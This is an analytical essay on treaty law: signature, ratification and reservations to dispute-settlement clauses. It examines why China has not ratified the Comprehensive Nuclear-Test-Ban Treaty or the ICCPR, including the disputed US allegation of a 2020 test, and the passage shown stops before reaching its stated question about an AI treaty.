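# China's Unratified Treaty Signatures and Reservations to Dispute Settlement Clauses, and What They Predict for an AI Treaty

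## What do signing, ratifying and reserving each commit a state to?

In 1996 China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear test explosions, and in 1998 it signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a UN human rights treaty. It has not ratified either one. When China does join a multilateral treaty, it often declares that it is not bound by the clause that sends disputes to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for cases between states. If governments ever negotiate a binding treaty on artificial intelligence, would China treat it the same way?

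### From signature to entry into force

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, sets out most of the rules on making treaties. China is a party to it, with a reservation to its article on judicial settlement.

Negotiators first adopt a text. At an international conference this takes two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority picks another rule. States then sign the text to endorse it formally, and for a few treaties signature is enough to bind them. Large multilateral treaties usually require ratification as well. In that case, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, signature only authenticates the text and expresses a willingness to continue the process. A state that has signed may go on to ratify, but it has not promised to.

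Ratification is the later act by which a signatory tells the other parties that it accepts the treaty as binding. It is distinct from the parliamentary vote that people often call ratification in everyday speech. For a multilateral treaty, consent normally takes effect when the state deposits a signed instrument with the depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's records. If a legislature approves a treaty in March and the foreign ministry deposits the instrument in June, the treaty does not bind the state before June.

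Even after a state deposits its ratification, the treaty does not bind it until the treaty enters into force. This happens on the terms set out in the treaty's text, often after a set number of ratifications. If the text has no such terms, the treaty enters into force only once all the negotiating states have consented to be bound. Until then, a state that has ratified is a "contracting State" and not yet a "party". The states that have ratified the CTBT are in this position.

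A state that never signed a treaty can become a party in one step by depositing an instrument of accession, if the treaty or its parties allow this. South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, says accession has the same legal effect as ratification. Because accession takes only one step, there is no period in which the state has signed the treaty but not accepted it.

### The signatory's duty

Article 18 of the Vienna Convention obliges a state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it to refrain from "acts which would defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty. It does not oblige the state to carry out the treaty's terms. Suppose a treaty requires its parties to return looted antiquities within five years. A state that has only signed may keep the antiquities in its museums, but it may not destroy them, because that would make their return impossible. Few treaties are this clear-cut, and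 Article 18 doesn't list the forbidden acts, so for most treaties states can argue about what the duty covers.

The duty ends when the signatory makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. The Convention prescribes no form for this, so a letter to the depositary should be enough. It also sets no time limit. A signatory that waits stays under the duty and can still ratify for as long as the treaty remains open to it. A state that has ratified has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, provided that this is not "unduly delayed".

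Article 4 limits the Convention to treaties concluded after it came into force for the states concerned. China did not join until 1997, when the texts of the CTBT and the ICCPR already existed, so for those two treaties the duty has to rest on customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through general practice. Article 4 leaves customary law untouched, and lawyers commonly treat Article 18 as a restatement of it.

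### Reservations and reciprocity

A reservation is a statement a state makes when signing or joining a treaty that excludes or changes the effect of one of the treaty's provisions for that state. The Convention's definition covers any such statement "however phrased or named", so a text headed "declaration" counts as a reservation if it does this. But not every statement attached to a ratification is a reservation. *Reservations and Declarations* records that China ratified the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the ICCPR's sister treaty, with a statement that Taiwan's earlier signature in the name of China was void. That statement was not a reservation because it changed none of the duties in the covenant.

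A state may make a reservation when it signs, ratifies or accedes to a treaty. If it makes one on signing, it must confirm it on ratifying. It cannot join a treaty without reservations and then add one after a dispute has begun, but it can withdraw a reservation at any time without anyone's consent.

Article 19 bars a reservation if the treaty prohibits it, if the treaty permits only specified reservations and this is not one of them, or if it is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. A reservation to a dispute settlement clause, which sets out how parties resolve disagreements about the treaty, is hard to challenge on the third ground unless the treaty's purpose is adjudication.

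Other states may object to a reservation, and a state that does not object within twelve months is presumed to accept it. If a state does object, the treaty still enters into force between it and the reserving state unless the objector definitely declares otherwise, but the provision in question does not apply between them to the extent of the reservation. So when the reservation is to a dispute clause, other states cannot take the reserving state to court under that clause, whether they accept the reservation or object to it. An objector can go further only by refusing treaty relations with the reserving state altogether, which means losing the rest of the treaty with that state as well.

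The rules are stricter for some kinds of treaty. If a small group of states has negotiated a treaty meant to apply in full among all of them, a reservation needs every party's acceptance. If the treaty founds an international organisation, a reservation needs the acceptance of the organisation's competent organ, unless the treaty provides otherwise. But a reservation that the treaty expressly authorises normally needs no acceptance.

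Reservations are also reciprocal under Article 21, so a reservation changes the provision for the reserving state and, to the same extent, for every other party in its dealings with that state. Suppose states A, B and C join a treaty whose Article 30 lets any party bring a dispute about the treaty to the ICJ, and only A reserves against Article 30. Article 30 then doesn't apply between A and either of the others, but B and C can still use it against each other.

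- B cannot sue A under the treaty, because A has not accepted the Court's jurisdiction.
- A cannot sue B under the treaty either, although B made no reservation.
- B and C can still sue each other, since A's reservation changes nothing between them.

A must still meet all its obligations to B and C in Articles 1 to 29. It has avoided binding rulings on whether it complies, but has given up its own right to seek such rulings against others.

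### How a dispute reaches a court or tribunal

No international court can hear a case against a state that has not consented. Two states can agree to send an existing dispute to the ICJ, but by then one of them may well prefer to avoid a judgment. If a state has consented in advance, another can sue it without further agreement, which lawyers call compulsory jurisdiction. Most of the Court's cases depend on it. *Prior Consent by States to the Jurisdiction of International Courts and Tribunals* (Vermeer and Akande, 2019) counts 150 contentious cases up to 1 December 2019. In 111 of them, one state sued based on prior consent, while only 18 came by special agreement between the two sides.

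States give this advance consent in two ways. The commoner is a clause in a treaty, which lawyers call a compromissory clause. A state that joins the treaty without a reservation accepts the Court's jurisdiction by the same act, but usually only for disputes about the interpretation or application of that treaty. (A few treaties go further and cover legal disputes in general. The Pact of Bogotá does so among 14 Latin American states.)

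The other way is to make a general declaration under Article 36(2) of the Court's Statute. According to the International Court of Justice's *Declarations recognizing the jurisdiction of the Court as compulsory* (2022), a state that does so may in principle sue any other state that has accepted the same obligation, and must answer if one of them sues it. Many declarations carry reservations. Vermeer and Akande trace the system to a compromise between small and middle powers, which wanted compulsory jurisdiction for everyone, and the leading great powers, which wanted to choose case by case. By April 2025, 74 of the 193 UN member states had made declarations, and more than 300 treaties gave the Court compulsory jurisdiction over some class of dispute, according to the United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025).

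A state that declines to make a general declaration can therefore still be brought before the Court. Applicants in the 111 cases relied on a clause in a particular treaty 59 times and on general declarations 53 times, sometimes on both. Each clause a state accepts is a separate basis for jurisdiction, so a government that wants to stay out of court has to check the dispute article of every treaty it joins.

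Arbitration is the main alternative to the ICJ. The two sides set up a tribunal for their case, and its award binds them, whereas a conciliator can only recommend. Treaties often provide for arbitration and the ICJ in sequence. Article 66(2) of the UN Convention against Corruption starts with negotiation. If that fails within a reasonable time, either side can demand arbitration. If they cannot agree on how to organise it within six months, either can go to the ICJ, so neither can block the case by stalling over the tribunal. Arbitration is still in use. The Permanent Court of Arbitration (2026), a body in The Hague that administers such proceedings, handled 251 cases in 2025, including some that were not between states.

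Dispute clauses also differ in how far they commit a state to adjudication. An opt-out clause, such as Article 66 of the corruption convention, binds each party to adjudication unless that party opts out. An opt-in clause, such as the one in the 2013 Minamata Convention on Mercury, binds only the parties that accept it by a further declaration. Under a consent-based clause, such as the one in the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, a case goes to court only if both sides agree at the time. Some treaties, as Vermeer and Akande note, contain a compulsory clause and prohibit reservations to it, so a reluctant state must either accept the clause or stay out of the treaty.

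This makes counts of reservations hard to interpret. A state that wants to avoid the ICJ has to file a statement under an opt-out clause. Under an opt-in clause it doesn't have to do anything, and under a consent-based clause it can wait for a dispute and refuse then. The absence of a reservation is therefore evidence of accepting adjudication only under an opt-out clause, which binds a state by default.

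### Who decides in China

In China, the NPC Standing Committee, the standing body of the national legislature, decides whether to ratify important treaties and, in practice, whether to attach reservations. Under its *Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties* (1990), the foreign ministry and any other department concerned submit a signed treaty to the State Council, the central government, which refers it to the Standing Committee. The President ratifies the treaty in accordance with the Committee's decision, and the foreign ministry deposits the instrument. This procedure covers political and border treaties, treaties inconsistent with Chinese law, and any treaty whose parties have agreed to require ratification. Other agreements go no further than the State Council, and the same division applies to accession. The law does not mention reservations, but the Committee includes them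 in its decisions. On 27 October 2005 it ratified the corruption convention and declared in the same sentence that Article 66(2) did not bind China, according to *NPCSC Decision on Ratifying the "UN Convention on Corruption"*, from the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body. Under rules in force since January 2023, officials must also report treaties that involve vital national interests to the Communist Party's Central Committee before China concludes them, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022). The rules set time limits for several steps, but none of those listed in China Justice Observer's *China Promulgates Regulations for Conclusion of International Treaties* (2022) applies to the State Council's referral to the Standing Committee. The 1990 law sets no deadline for the referral either, so a signed treaty can apparently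 wait at that stage for years without anyone voting against it.

### Five courses open to a state

A government with a finished treaty text in front of it can do one of five things.

| Course | What the state owes | Can another party sue it under the treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | Nothing under the treaty, though customary law may impose similar duties | No |
| Sign and wait | Only not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose | No |
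| Join with a reservation | Everything except what it has reserved against | No, if the reservation covers the whole dispute clause |
| Join using an exclusion the treaty offers | Everything except what the exclusion removes | Only over matters outside the exclusion, if the clause is compulsory |
| Join in full | Everything | Yes under a compulsory clause; otherwise only if it opts in or agrees at the time |

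China has used the middle three. In 2014 it acceded to the agreement that set up the International Anti-Corruption Academy and declared that Article 19, on dispute settlement, did not bind it, according to *2014年中国参加的多边公约一览表* (2015), the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' list of multilateral treaties China joined that year. When it ratified the convention founding the International Organization for Mediation, signed in Hong Kong in May 2025, it used two of the convention's own articles to keep its World Trade Organization disputes away from the new body, according to IOMed (2025). China has also excluded matters other than disputes. When it ratified the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants, it used Article 25(4) so that amendments to three of the annexes would bind it only if it accepted them, according to a summary of the decision in FAOLEX, the UN Food and Agriculture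 Organization's legal database.

Reservations can overlap with the exclusions that a treaty offers. China's declaration on the corruption convention was both, since the convention specifically permits that reservation. In practice, other parties have little ground for complaint when a state uses an exclusion that they wrote into the text.

A state can also leave a treaty unratified for years and then ratify it with a reservation. China signed the Beijing Convention, on unlawful acts against civil aviation, in September 2010. China Justice Observer's *China Ratifies Convention on the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* (2022) reports that the Standing Committee decided to ratify it in October 2022 and declared that Article 20(1) would not bind China.

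## Why has China signed the nuclear test ban treaty but not ratified it?

China took part in negotiating the CTBT from start to finish and was the second state to sign it, after the United States. It therefore cannot explain thirty years without ratification by saying it had no part in writing the text. Of China's two best-known unratified treaties, the CTBT is also more like a possible AI treaty, because it limits a technology with military uses and relies on monitoring and inspection to check compliance.

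### The negotiations in Geneva

The Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva, negotiated the treaty between January 1994 and August 1996, according to *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China had announced in October 1993 that it wanted the work finished no later than 1996. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a summary sympathetic to Beijing from the Stanford research centre CISAC, describes the negotiations as the first important multilateral disarmament talks that China attended throughout.

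China and most other states disagreed about what the ban should cover. China wanted to allow "peaceful nuclear explosions", meaning blasts for civilian purposes, under strict authorisation and verification. The states without nuclear weapons wanted no exceptions, although some were at first ready to overlook extremely small experiments if the five recognised nuclear powers could agree on them. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, China reportedly preferred a much higher limit for any permitted experiments, in the hundreds of tonnes of TNT. The final text bans all nuclear explosions, however small. Any party can ask a review conference, which may meet every ten years, to consider permitting underground explosions for peaceful purposes.

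In the last stage of the talks, China also held out over on-site inspections, which it feared other states would abuse, and insisted that every state able to test had to join before the treaty took effect. CISAC lists these states as the five nuclear powers, India, Israel and Pakistan. China objected to the use of intelligence from spies as evidence against a party, and repeated this objection when it signed.

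Meanwhile, China kept testing. It exploded a device on 15 May 1995, less than three days after the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) extended it indefinitely. China's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (1996) announced another test on 8 June 1996 and reaffirmed the country's support for a ban. China's last announced test followed in July. China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026) reports that on 29 July the government announced it would suspend testing from the next day. Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026) puts China's total at 45 tests since 1964. The United States had carried out more than a thousand.

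### Signature and the 44-state rule

China signed on 24 September 1996, the day the treaty opened for signature, and attached a five-part declaration, reproduced in the UN Treaty Collection's *Traité d'interdiction complète des essais nucléaires*. China said it was ready to help speed up ratification and entry into force. It called on the states with the largest arsenals to keep cutting them, and on all nuclear powers to renounce first use. It accepted verification under the treaty's terms but firmly opposed any "abuse" of verification, including espionage, that infringed China's sovereignty. It declared that, as long as large arsenals existed, its supreme national interest required it to keep its own weapons safe, reliable and effective.

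None of this amounts to a reservation. The passage on reliability is somewhat relevant to China's later conduct, since states use test explosions to check that their weapons work. But China did not claim to need explosions for this, and CISAC's summary states that China would maintain its weapons without them.

The treaty enters into force 180 days after 44 named states have all deposited their ratifications. These states, listed in Annex 2, are the five nuclear powers, India, Pakistan, Israel and other states with nuclear capabilities. Thirty-five of them have ratified, as have 144 other states whose ratifications don't count towards entry into force. Any one of the 44 can therefore block the treaty for everyone. China had argued for a narrower version of this rule to make sure that a ban would also bind its nuclear-capable neighbours, and the rule that was adopted gave China a veto as well.

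Nine of the 44 are missing.

| State | Signed | Ratification |
|---|---|---|
| China | 24 September 1996 | None |
| Egypt | 14 October 1996 | None |
| Iran | 24 September 1996 | None |
| Israel | 25 September 1996 | None |
| Russia | 24 September 1996 | Ratified in 2000, withdrew its ratification in 2023 |
| United States | 24 September 1996 | None; the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 |
| India, North Korea, Pakistan | Never | None |

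Russia remains a signatory. *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) reports that Russian officials said the country withdrew its ratification in response to the US failure to ratify, and warned that Russia would conduct a nuclear test if the United States did. Support elsewhere is still growing slowly. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* records that Tonga signed and ratified on the same day in July 2026, which brought the totals to 188 signatures and 179 ratifications.

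### China's promises to ratify

China seemed close to ratifying the treaty in 1999. On 26 March President Jiang Zemin promised that it would go to the National People's Congress "very soon", according to the Acronym Institute. He repeated the promise in a newspaper article in June. A Carnegie Endowment (1999) analysis took this as a sign that China might ratify that year, but noted that tension with Washington could delay the submission. In early October Sha Zukang, formerly China's chief negotiator in Geneva, told a conference in Vienna that China would try to speed up ratification, following a full review of the treaty and the international security environment, according to *China to Speed up Ratification Process of CTBT, Official Says* (1999).

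On 13 October the US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, according to *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German research institute SWP. Approval needed a two-thirds majority. Just before the vote, another Carnegie Endowment (1999) commentary predicted that neither Russia nor China would ratify if the United States did not.

China's foreign ministry immediately expressed regret at the vote, said that the moratorium would continue and promised to speed up its own work on ratification, according to Wilkison (1999), in *China-US-Test Ban*. The Independent reported that, about two weeks after the vote, Sha said ratification was "only a matter of time", though he added that US approval would "facilitate" it. The government then formally submitted the treaty to the legislature, according to a Nautilus Institute account written within about two years of India's and Pakistan's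 1998 tests. The treaty therefore cleared the State Council but stalled in the legislature.

China continued to promise that it would work towards ratification. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2010) said that the government would "continue to promote the ratification". At a UN conference in 2017, China promised to do its utmost to push ratification, according to the ministry's *Uphold International Consensus on Nuclear-Test-Ban, Safeguard International Peace and Security* (2017).

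Recent statements have been less specific. In October 2025 a foreign ministry spokesperson spoke of preparing to fulfil the treaty's obligations. In February 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, spoke of domestic preparations for implementing the treaty and asked the United States to support its early entry into force. Neither official promised that China would ratify. A *China Daily* commentary for the moratorium's thirtieth anniversary, in July 2026, praised China's restraint in similar terms and credited it with supporting the treaty's entry into force. Critics see such language mainly as cover for China's growing arsenal. *How China uses the Non-Aligned Movement to avoid nuclear accountability* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) argues that China avoids scrutiny of that arsenal by tailoring its disarmament messages to developing countries.

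### What China has done as a signatory

Apart from the disputed US allegations, there is no sign that China has tested since July 1996. As a signatory, it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose. On 15 September 2016 the five nuclear powers, including China, jointly stated that any nuclear test explosion would defeat that object and purpose, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026). The treaty's central obligation therefore already applies to China in practice, although the treaty is not in force.

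China's part of the monitoring network came into use slowly. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), the Vienna body preparing for the treaty's entry into force, runs a worldwide network of stations that monitor for explosions and sample the air for radioactive traces. It certifies each station that meets its technical standards. Eleven of the facilities are in China, and the first to be certified was the Lanzhou radionuclide station in December 2016, twenty years after China signed. Four more followed in 2017, two of them seismic, according to CGTN's *China plays bigger role in nuclear nonproliferation*. When Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, visited in October 2025, he presented a certificate for an infrasound station in Kunming and attended the start of certification for seismic stations in Xi'an and Shanghai, according to Global Times' *China safeguards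 intl nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation regime* (2025). At least six of China's eleven facilities are therefore certified, compared with 307 of a planned 337 worldwide.

China has a mixed record on sharing data. The US State Department reported in 2020 that China had blocked the CTBTO's access to data from its seismic sensors, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* by PISM, a Polish research institute. A US official quoted in the Tribune Chronicle's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026) said China has also refused to let the international community place seismic stations as close to Lop Nur, its test site in Xinjiang, as the United States allows near its own site in Nevada.

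China has been more helpful on inspections than its stance in Geneva might suggest. It contributed mobile equipment for detecting radioactive gas during inspections, and in 2013 it agreed to host a technical workshop on inspections in Yangzhou, according to the CTBTO. But this help was for other people's exercises and gave nobody a right to inspect Lop Nur. When the Biden administration invited observers from the other nuclear powers to the Nevada site, China and Russia declined, according to SWP.

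China also helps to pay for the system. Signatories fund the CTBTO before the treaty is in force, though Colombia and Guatemala declared that they would owe nothing until it entered into force. China made no such declaration, and SWP counts it among the organisation's funders. In August 2026 the United States still had not paid its contribution for the year.

### The alleged test of June 2020

The United States has suspected China of testing since at least 2019, when the State Department reported that China had "probably" carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments the year before, but did not accuse it of violating the treaty. TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* notes that the department's April 2025 compliance report did not mention any such Chinese testing. In October 2025 President Donald Trump said that other countries had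 testing programmes and ordered US tests "on an equal basis". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* reports that the energy secretary quickly denied any plan to resume nuclear testing, and that the United States had not resumed it by late September 2026.

Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, made the first direct accusation on 6 February 2026. He told the Conference on Disarmament that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. He said China had hidden its testing by "decoupling", which means exploding a device in a large underground cavity so that less of the energy reaches the surrounding rock.

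The United States gave its evidence later that month. A seismic station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from Lop Nur, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event, according to *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026). Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, called it a "probable explosion" and said it did not look like an earthquake or mining blasts. He estimated the yield at 10 tonnes, assuming no decoupling, according to SpaceWar.

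On the day of DiNanno's speech, Floyd said in a CTBTO (2026) statement that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time, and that later analysis had not changed this finding. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. A second CTBTO (2026) statement, on 17 February, reported two very small events 12 seconds apart, both far below the 500-tonne level. The organisation could not assess their cause with confidence. Floyd added that other parts of the treaty could help with smaller explosions, but only once the treaty is in force.

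China denied the charge throughout. On 11 February, its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited Floyd's first statement as proof that the accusation was groundless (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna*, 2026). The second statement later weakened that argument. On 23 February, Shen (2026) said in *Remarks by H.E. Amb. SHEN Jian at the High-Level Segment* that China had "never conducted any activities in violation of the CTBT" and accused the United States of looking for an excuse to resume testing. Neither ambassador offered another explanation for the seismic signals.

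Independent analysts have not settled whether China conducted the test. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a small signal from the Lop Nur region at the time of the alleged test. Either an explosion or an earthquake could have produced the pattern of waves, and the two are especially hard to tell apart with data from only one good station. Liang reports that NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the claim. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared pictures of the site's northern tunnels from March 2020 with those from three days after the alleged test. They saw no significant change, though a test could have taken place elsewhere on the site or left no visible trace.

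SWP's analysis goes further than the others. It reads the two signals as an explosion followed by the collapse of the cavity, and multiplies the 10-tonne estimate by 20 to 40 to allow for decoupling. It argues that the resulting 200 to 400 tonnes is more than permitted experiments would produce. But the multiplication assumes decoupling, which is part of what the United States has to prove. The coordinates in the CTBTO's second statement are also nearly 60 kilometres apart, too far for a blast and the collapse of its own cavity, unless the locations are badly wrong, which is possible with signals this weak. SWP calls the evidence inconclusive, and in October 2026 the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) still described the accusations as unconfirmed. The alleged test is therefore weak evidence about why China has not ratified.

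### Three explanations against the dates

In *US can untie the nuclear knot* (2014), the former negotiator Sha blamed the Chinese legislature's hesitation on US behaviour and wrote that China "would definitely follow" if the United States ratified. In 2025 the United States cast the only vote against a UN committee resolution on the treaty and said it was "not currently pursuing" ratification, according to Mukhatzhanova and Alvira.

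The dates only partly support Sha. China made its most definite promises before the Senate vote, and its progress stopped soon afterwards. But by the time of the vote China had already gone three years without ratifying, while Britain and France had both ratified in April 1998. Chinese officials also said after the vote that they would go ahead anyway. Waiting was a choice, since nine of the 35 named states that have ratified did so after the Senate vote, as did Russia in 2000, contrary to the Carnegie forecast. Sha was also giving a personal view in a state newspaper, and fifteen years earlier he had described US approval only as helpful.

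China may instead want to keep the option to test. It has a motive, since it has far less test data than the United States or Russia and is expanding its arsenal. According to SWP, the arsenal has grown from 300 to 600 warheads in recent years and is projected to reach 1,500 by 2035. China has also resumed drilling and construction at its Lop Nur test site, although SWP notes similar work at the US and Russian sites.

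Withholding ratification preserves very little legal freedom, since ratifying would hardly add to China's duties before the treaty enters into force. Even after ratifying, China could withdraw if extraordinary events jeopardised its supreme interests, and Russia has shown that a state can take back a ratification before the treaty takes effect. Withholding ratification does let China block entry into force, and with it on-site inspections at Lop Nur. China fought hard over inspections in Geneva, so this is a more plausible motive than a wish to test freely. But eight other states whose ratification is required are also missing, so China doesn't need its veto at present. The alleged experiments might help to explain why China has not revived ratification, but they date from 2018 and 2020, long after it stalled.

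The third possibility is that China's leaders have not considered ratification urgent. China took twelve years to ratify the Beijing Convention on aviation security, so a long delay need not mean opposition. Its slow progress in certifying monitoring stations also suggests low priority. But Jiang promised action twice in 1999, and the government submitted the treaty for ratification. Low priority therefore fits the years since 2000 much better than it fits 1999. It may also result from the US position, since China has little reason to put effort into a ratification that cannot bring the treaty into force.

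On balance, waiting for the United States best explains why ratification stopped around 2000, but not why China didn't ratify before the United States, as Russia did, when doing so would have added little legal burden. China may have wanted to avoid inspections or simply seen no urgency.

US ratification would reveal the most about China's reasons. If China followed within a year or two, Sha would have been right. If China still held back, it would more likely be because it wants to avoid inspections or keep the option to test, particularly if it raised new objections to inspections. If China ratified while the United States stayed out, US ratification could not have been a firm condition.

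Some evidence could come sooner. Records of what the NPC Standing Committee did with the treaty after receiving it would show whether members objected to its terms, decided to wait for the United States to ratify or never took it up. China could also let outsiders take measurements at its Lop Nur test site. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the US nuclear weapons agency, proposed that the United States, Russia and China use radiation detectors to observe each other's permitted experiments, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). If China accepted such visits, or seismic stations closer to the site, that would considerably weaken the case that it is protecting an option to test. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because China has objected to intrusive verification since the Geneva talks.

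## Why has China not ratified the covenant on civil and political rights?

China signed the ICCPR on 5 October 1998. The covenant guarantees rights including a fair trial before an independent court, freedom of expression and regular free elections. It has been in force since 1976, so China cannot blame its delay on other states that have stayed out. By 2013 China was the only permanent member of the UN Security Council that had not joined, according to Human Rights Watch, a New York campaign group.

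### The signing and the diplomacy around it

China signed the covenant after months of bargaining with Western governments. Human Rights Watch said on the day of the signing that Britain had led the European Union earlier that year in dropping criticism of China at the UN Commission on Human Rights in Geneva, in exchange for Chinese pledges to sign. The Clinton administration also gave up its action there, and pressed China for months to sign before the president's visit in June.

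China waited until October to sign the covenant, when the timing suited it. Mary Robinson, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had finished a visit to China and Tibet on 14 September. The signing date became public a week beforehand, when Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan met Clinton at the White House. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, was due in Beijing the day after the signing. Sidney Jones, who ran Human Rights Watch's Asia division, said China's promise to sign had "bought international silence on its human rights practices".

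That is a campaigner's interpretation, but the order of events supports it, because the Western concessions came before China signed. China had also pledged only to sign, so signing fulfilled its side of the bargain. It announced no timetable for ratification.

### The sister covenant

China moved much faster on the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which covers matters such as work, health and education. It signed that covenant on 27 October 1997 and ratified it on 27 March 2001, according to a table from the UN Human Rights Council.

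When China ratified the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, it declared that it would apply Article 8(1)(a) consistently with its constitution, Trade Union Law and Labour Law, as *Reservations and Declarations* records. That article gives everyone the right to form trade unions and to join the union of their choice. In effect, the declaration protected China's existing system, in which every union must belong to the official All-China Federation of Trade Unions. In April 2002, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden objected that the declaration was in substance a reservation. Norway complained that a bare reference to national law left other parties unable to assess what China had excluded. But none of the three refused treaty relations with China, so the objections had little effect on it.

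China was able to join the economic covenant by setting aside one clause, but the ICCPR, which dates from the same day in 1966, conflicts with Chinese law at several points. The economic covenant mostly obliges a state to work towards its rights progressively, as far as its resources allow, while the ICCPR obliges a state to respect and ensure its rights from the start and to change its laws where they fall short.

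Whether a treaty conflicts with Chinese law has mattered before. China ratified the UN convention on discrimination against women in 1980, about two months after signing it. The State Council told the legislature, as one of the reasons to ratify, that the convention did not conflict with the constitution, the Marriage Law or other Chinese law (Liu, Xian and Li, 2024, *China's Pragmatic Approach to International Human Rights Law*). Abuses that a treaty prohibits seem to be less of an obstacle. China ratified the convention against torture in 1988, and researchers have since continued to find torture by the police and other investigators.

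### Where Chinese law falls short

Article 6 of the ICCPR limits the death penalty to the most serious crimes but doesn't require abolition, which a separate protocol covers. In February 2011 China's legislature removed the penalty from 13 crimes. China cited this step in its replies to other governments in the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Working Group on the Universal Periodic Review* (2014). It also said that it had no separate figures for death sentences, because its statistics combine them with life sentences and prison terms of more than five years. Outsiders therefore cannot check how sparingly Chinese courts use the penalty. China could close most of the gap between its law and Article 6 by removing the penalty from more crimes.

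Article 9 of the covenant prohibits arbitrary detention and entitles anyone detained to have a court rule on whether the detention is lawful. China's largest reform in this area came on 28 December 2013, when the NPC Standing Committee abolished re-education through labour, a system of detention without trial. China released those still serving time under it. According to Liu and colleagues, the authorities now handle such cases through police-imposed administrative punishment or the criminal courts.

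Other forms of detention remain, including residential surveillance at a designated location, which lets police confine a suspect at a place they choose. China described this as "non-custodial" in its replies in the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Working Group on the Universal Periodic Review* (2024). In *Why China Should Unsign the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, the legal scholar Lewis (2020) says that China has expanded the Communist Party's own power to detain people without judicial process. She also cites the detention of at least a million Uighurs and members of other Muslim minorities in camps. China denies that there is any arbitrary detention in Xinjiang.

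**Fair trial.** Criminal procedure has changed more than any other area. Under the 1979 code, defence lawyers could see the defendant only once the case reached the trial stage, and had at most seven days to prepare. A revision in 1996 gave them limited access during the police investigation, although the police decided when meetings took place and could sit in on them. A further revision in 2012 did four things:

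- It recognised lawyers as defenders from the investigation stage.
- It widened legal aid.
- It told courts to exclude confessions obtained by torture.
- It required the police to record interrogations in major cases.

Torture has become less frequent since 2012, but Liu and colleagues find it hard to say how much of the decline is due to the exclusion rules and how much to the cameras.

In 2018 another revision added a plea leniency system to the code. A defendant who admits guilt and accepts punishment can receive a lighter sentence, which the prosecutor proposes. By 2021 this system resolved 89.4 percent of criminal cases, so most defendants never go through the full procedure that the earlier reforms had improved. Field research cited by Liu and colleagues found that police often press suspects to sign the papers without giving them time to read them. Article 14 also requires independent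 courts, while Chinese courts work under the Party's leadership. In the UN Human Rights Council's *National report submitted in accordance with Human Rights Council resolutions 5/1* (2023), China conceded a gap between its "judicial capacity" and public demand for fairness and justice.

**Association.** Article 22 protects the freedom to form associations, including trade unions, so China would face the same problem as it did with the sister covenant. The number of registered groups has grown from 387,000 non-governmental organisations at the end of 2007, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *National Report Submitted in Accordance with Paragraph 15 (A) of the Annex* (2008), to some 890,000 "social organizations" at the end of 2022. But these groups exist with the state's permission. Liu and colleagues note that international human rights groups have had to leave or move to less sensitive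 work since China passed a law on foreign organisations in 2016. In 2024 China answered criticism by saying that it protects association "in accordance with the law", which leaves open whether the law itself meets Article 22.

**Elections.** Article 25 requires genuine periodic elections by universal and equal suffrage. Chinese voters directly elect deputies only to county and township congresses, and those deputies choose the members of the congresses above them. By 2013 China had adopted the same ratio of deputies to population in towns and in the countryside, according to a UN Human Rights Council summary, which brought the system closer to equal suffrage. China also reported direct elections for more than 98 percent of villagers' committees. Eight other parties exist, but China's 2008 report described them as cooperating under the Communist Party's leadership. Voters therefore cannot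 remove the ruling party, and reforming criminal procedure would not change that.

### What China has told UN reviews

In the Universal Periodic Review, UN members examine each state's human rights record every few years and make recommendations, which the state can accept or decline. China has been reviewed four times, and its language on ratifying the covenant has become steadily weaker.

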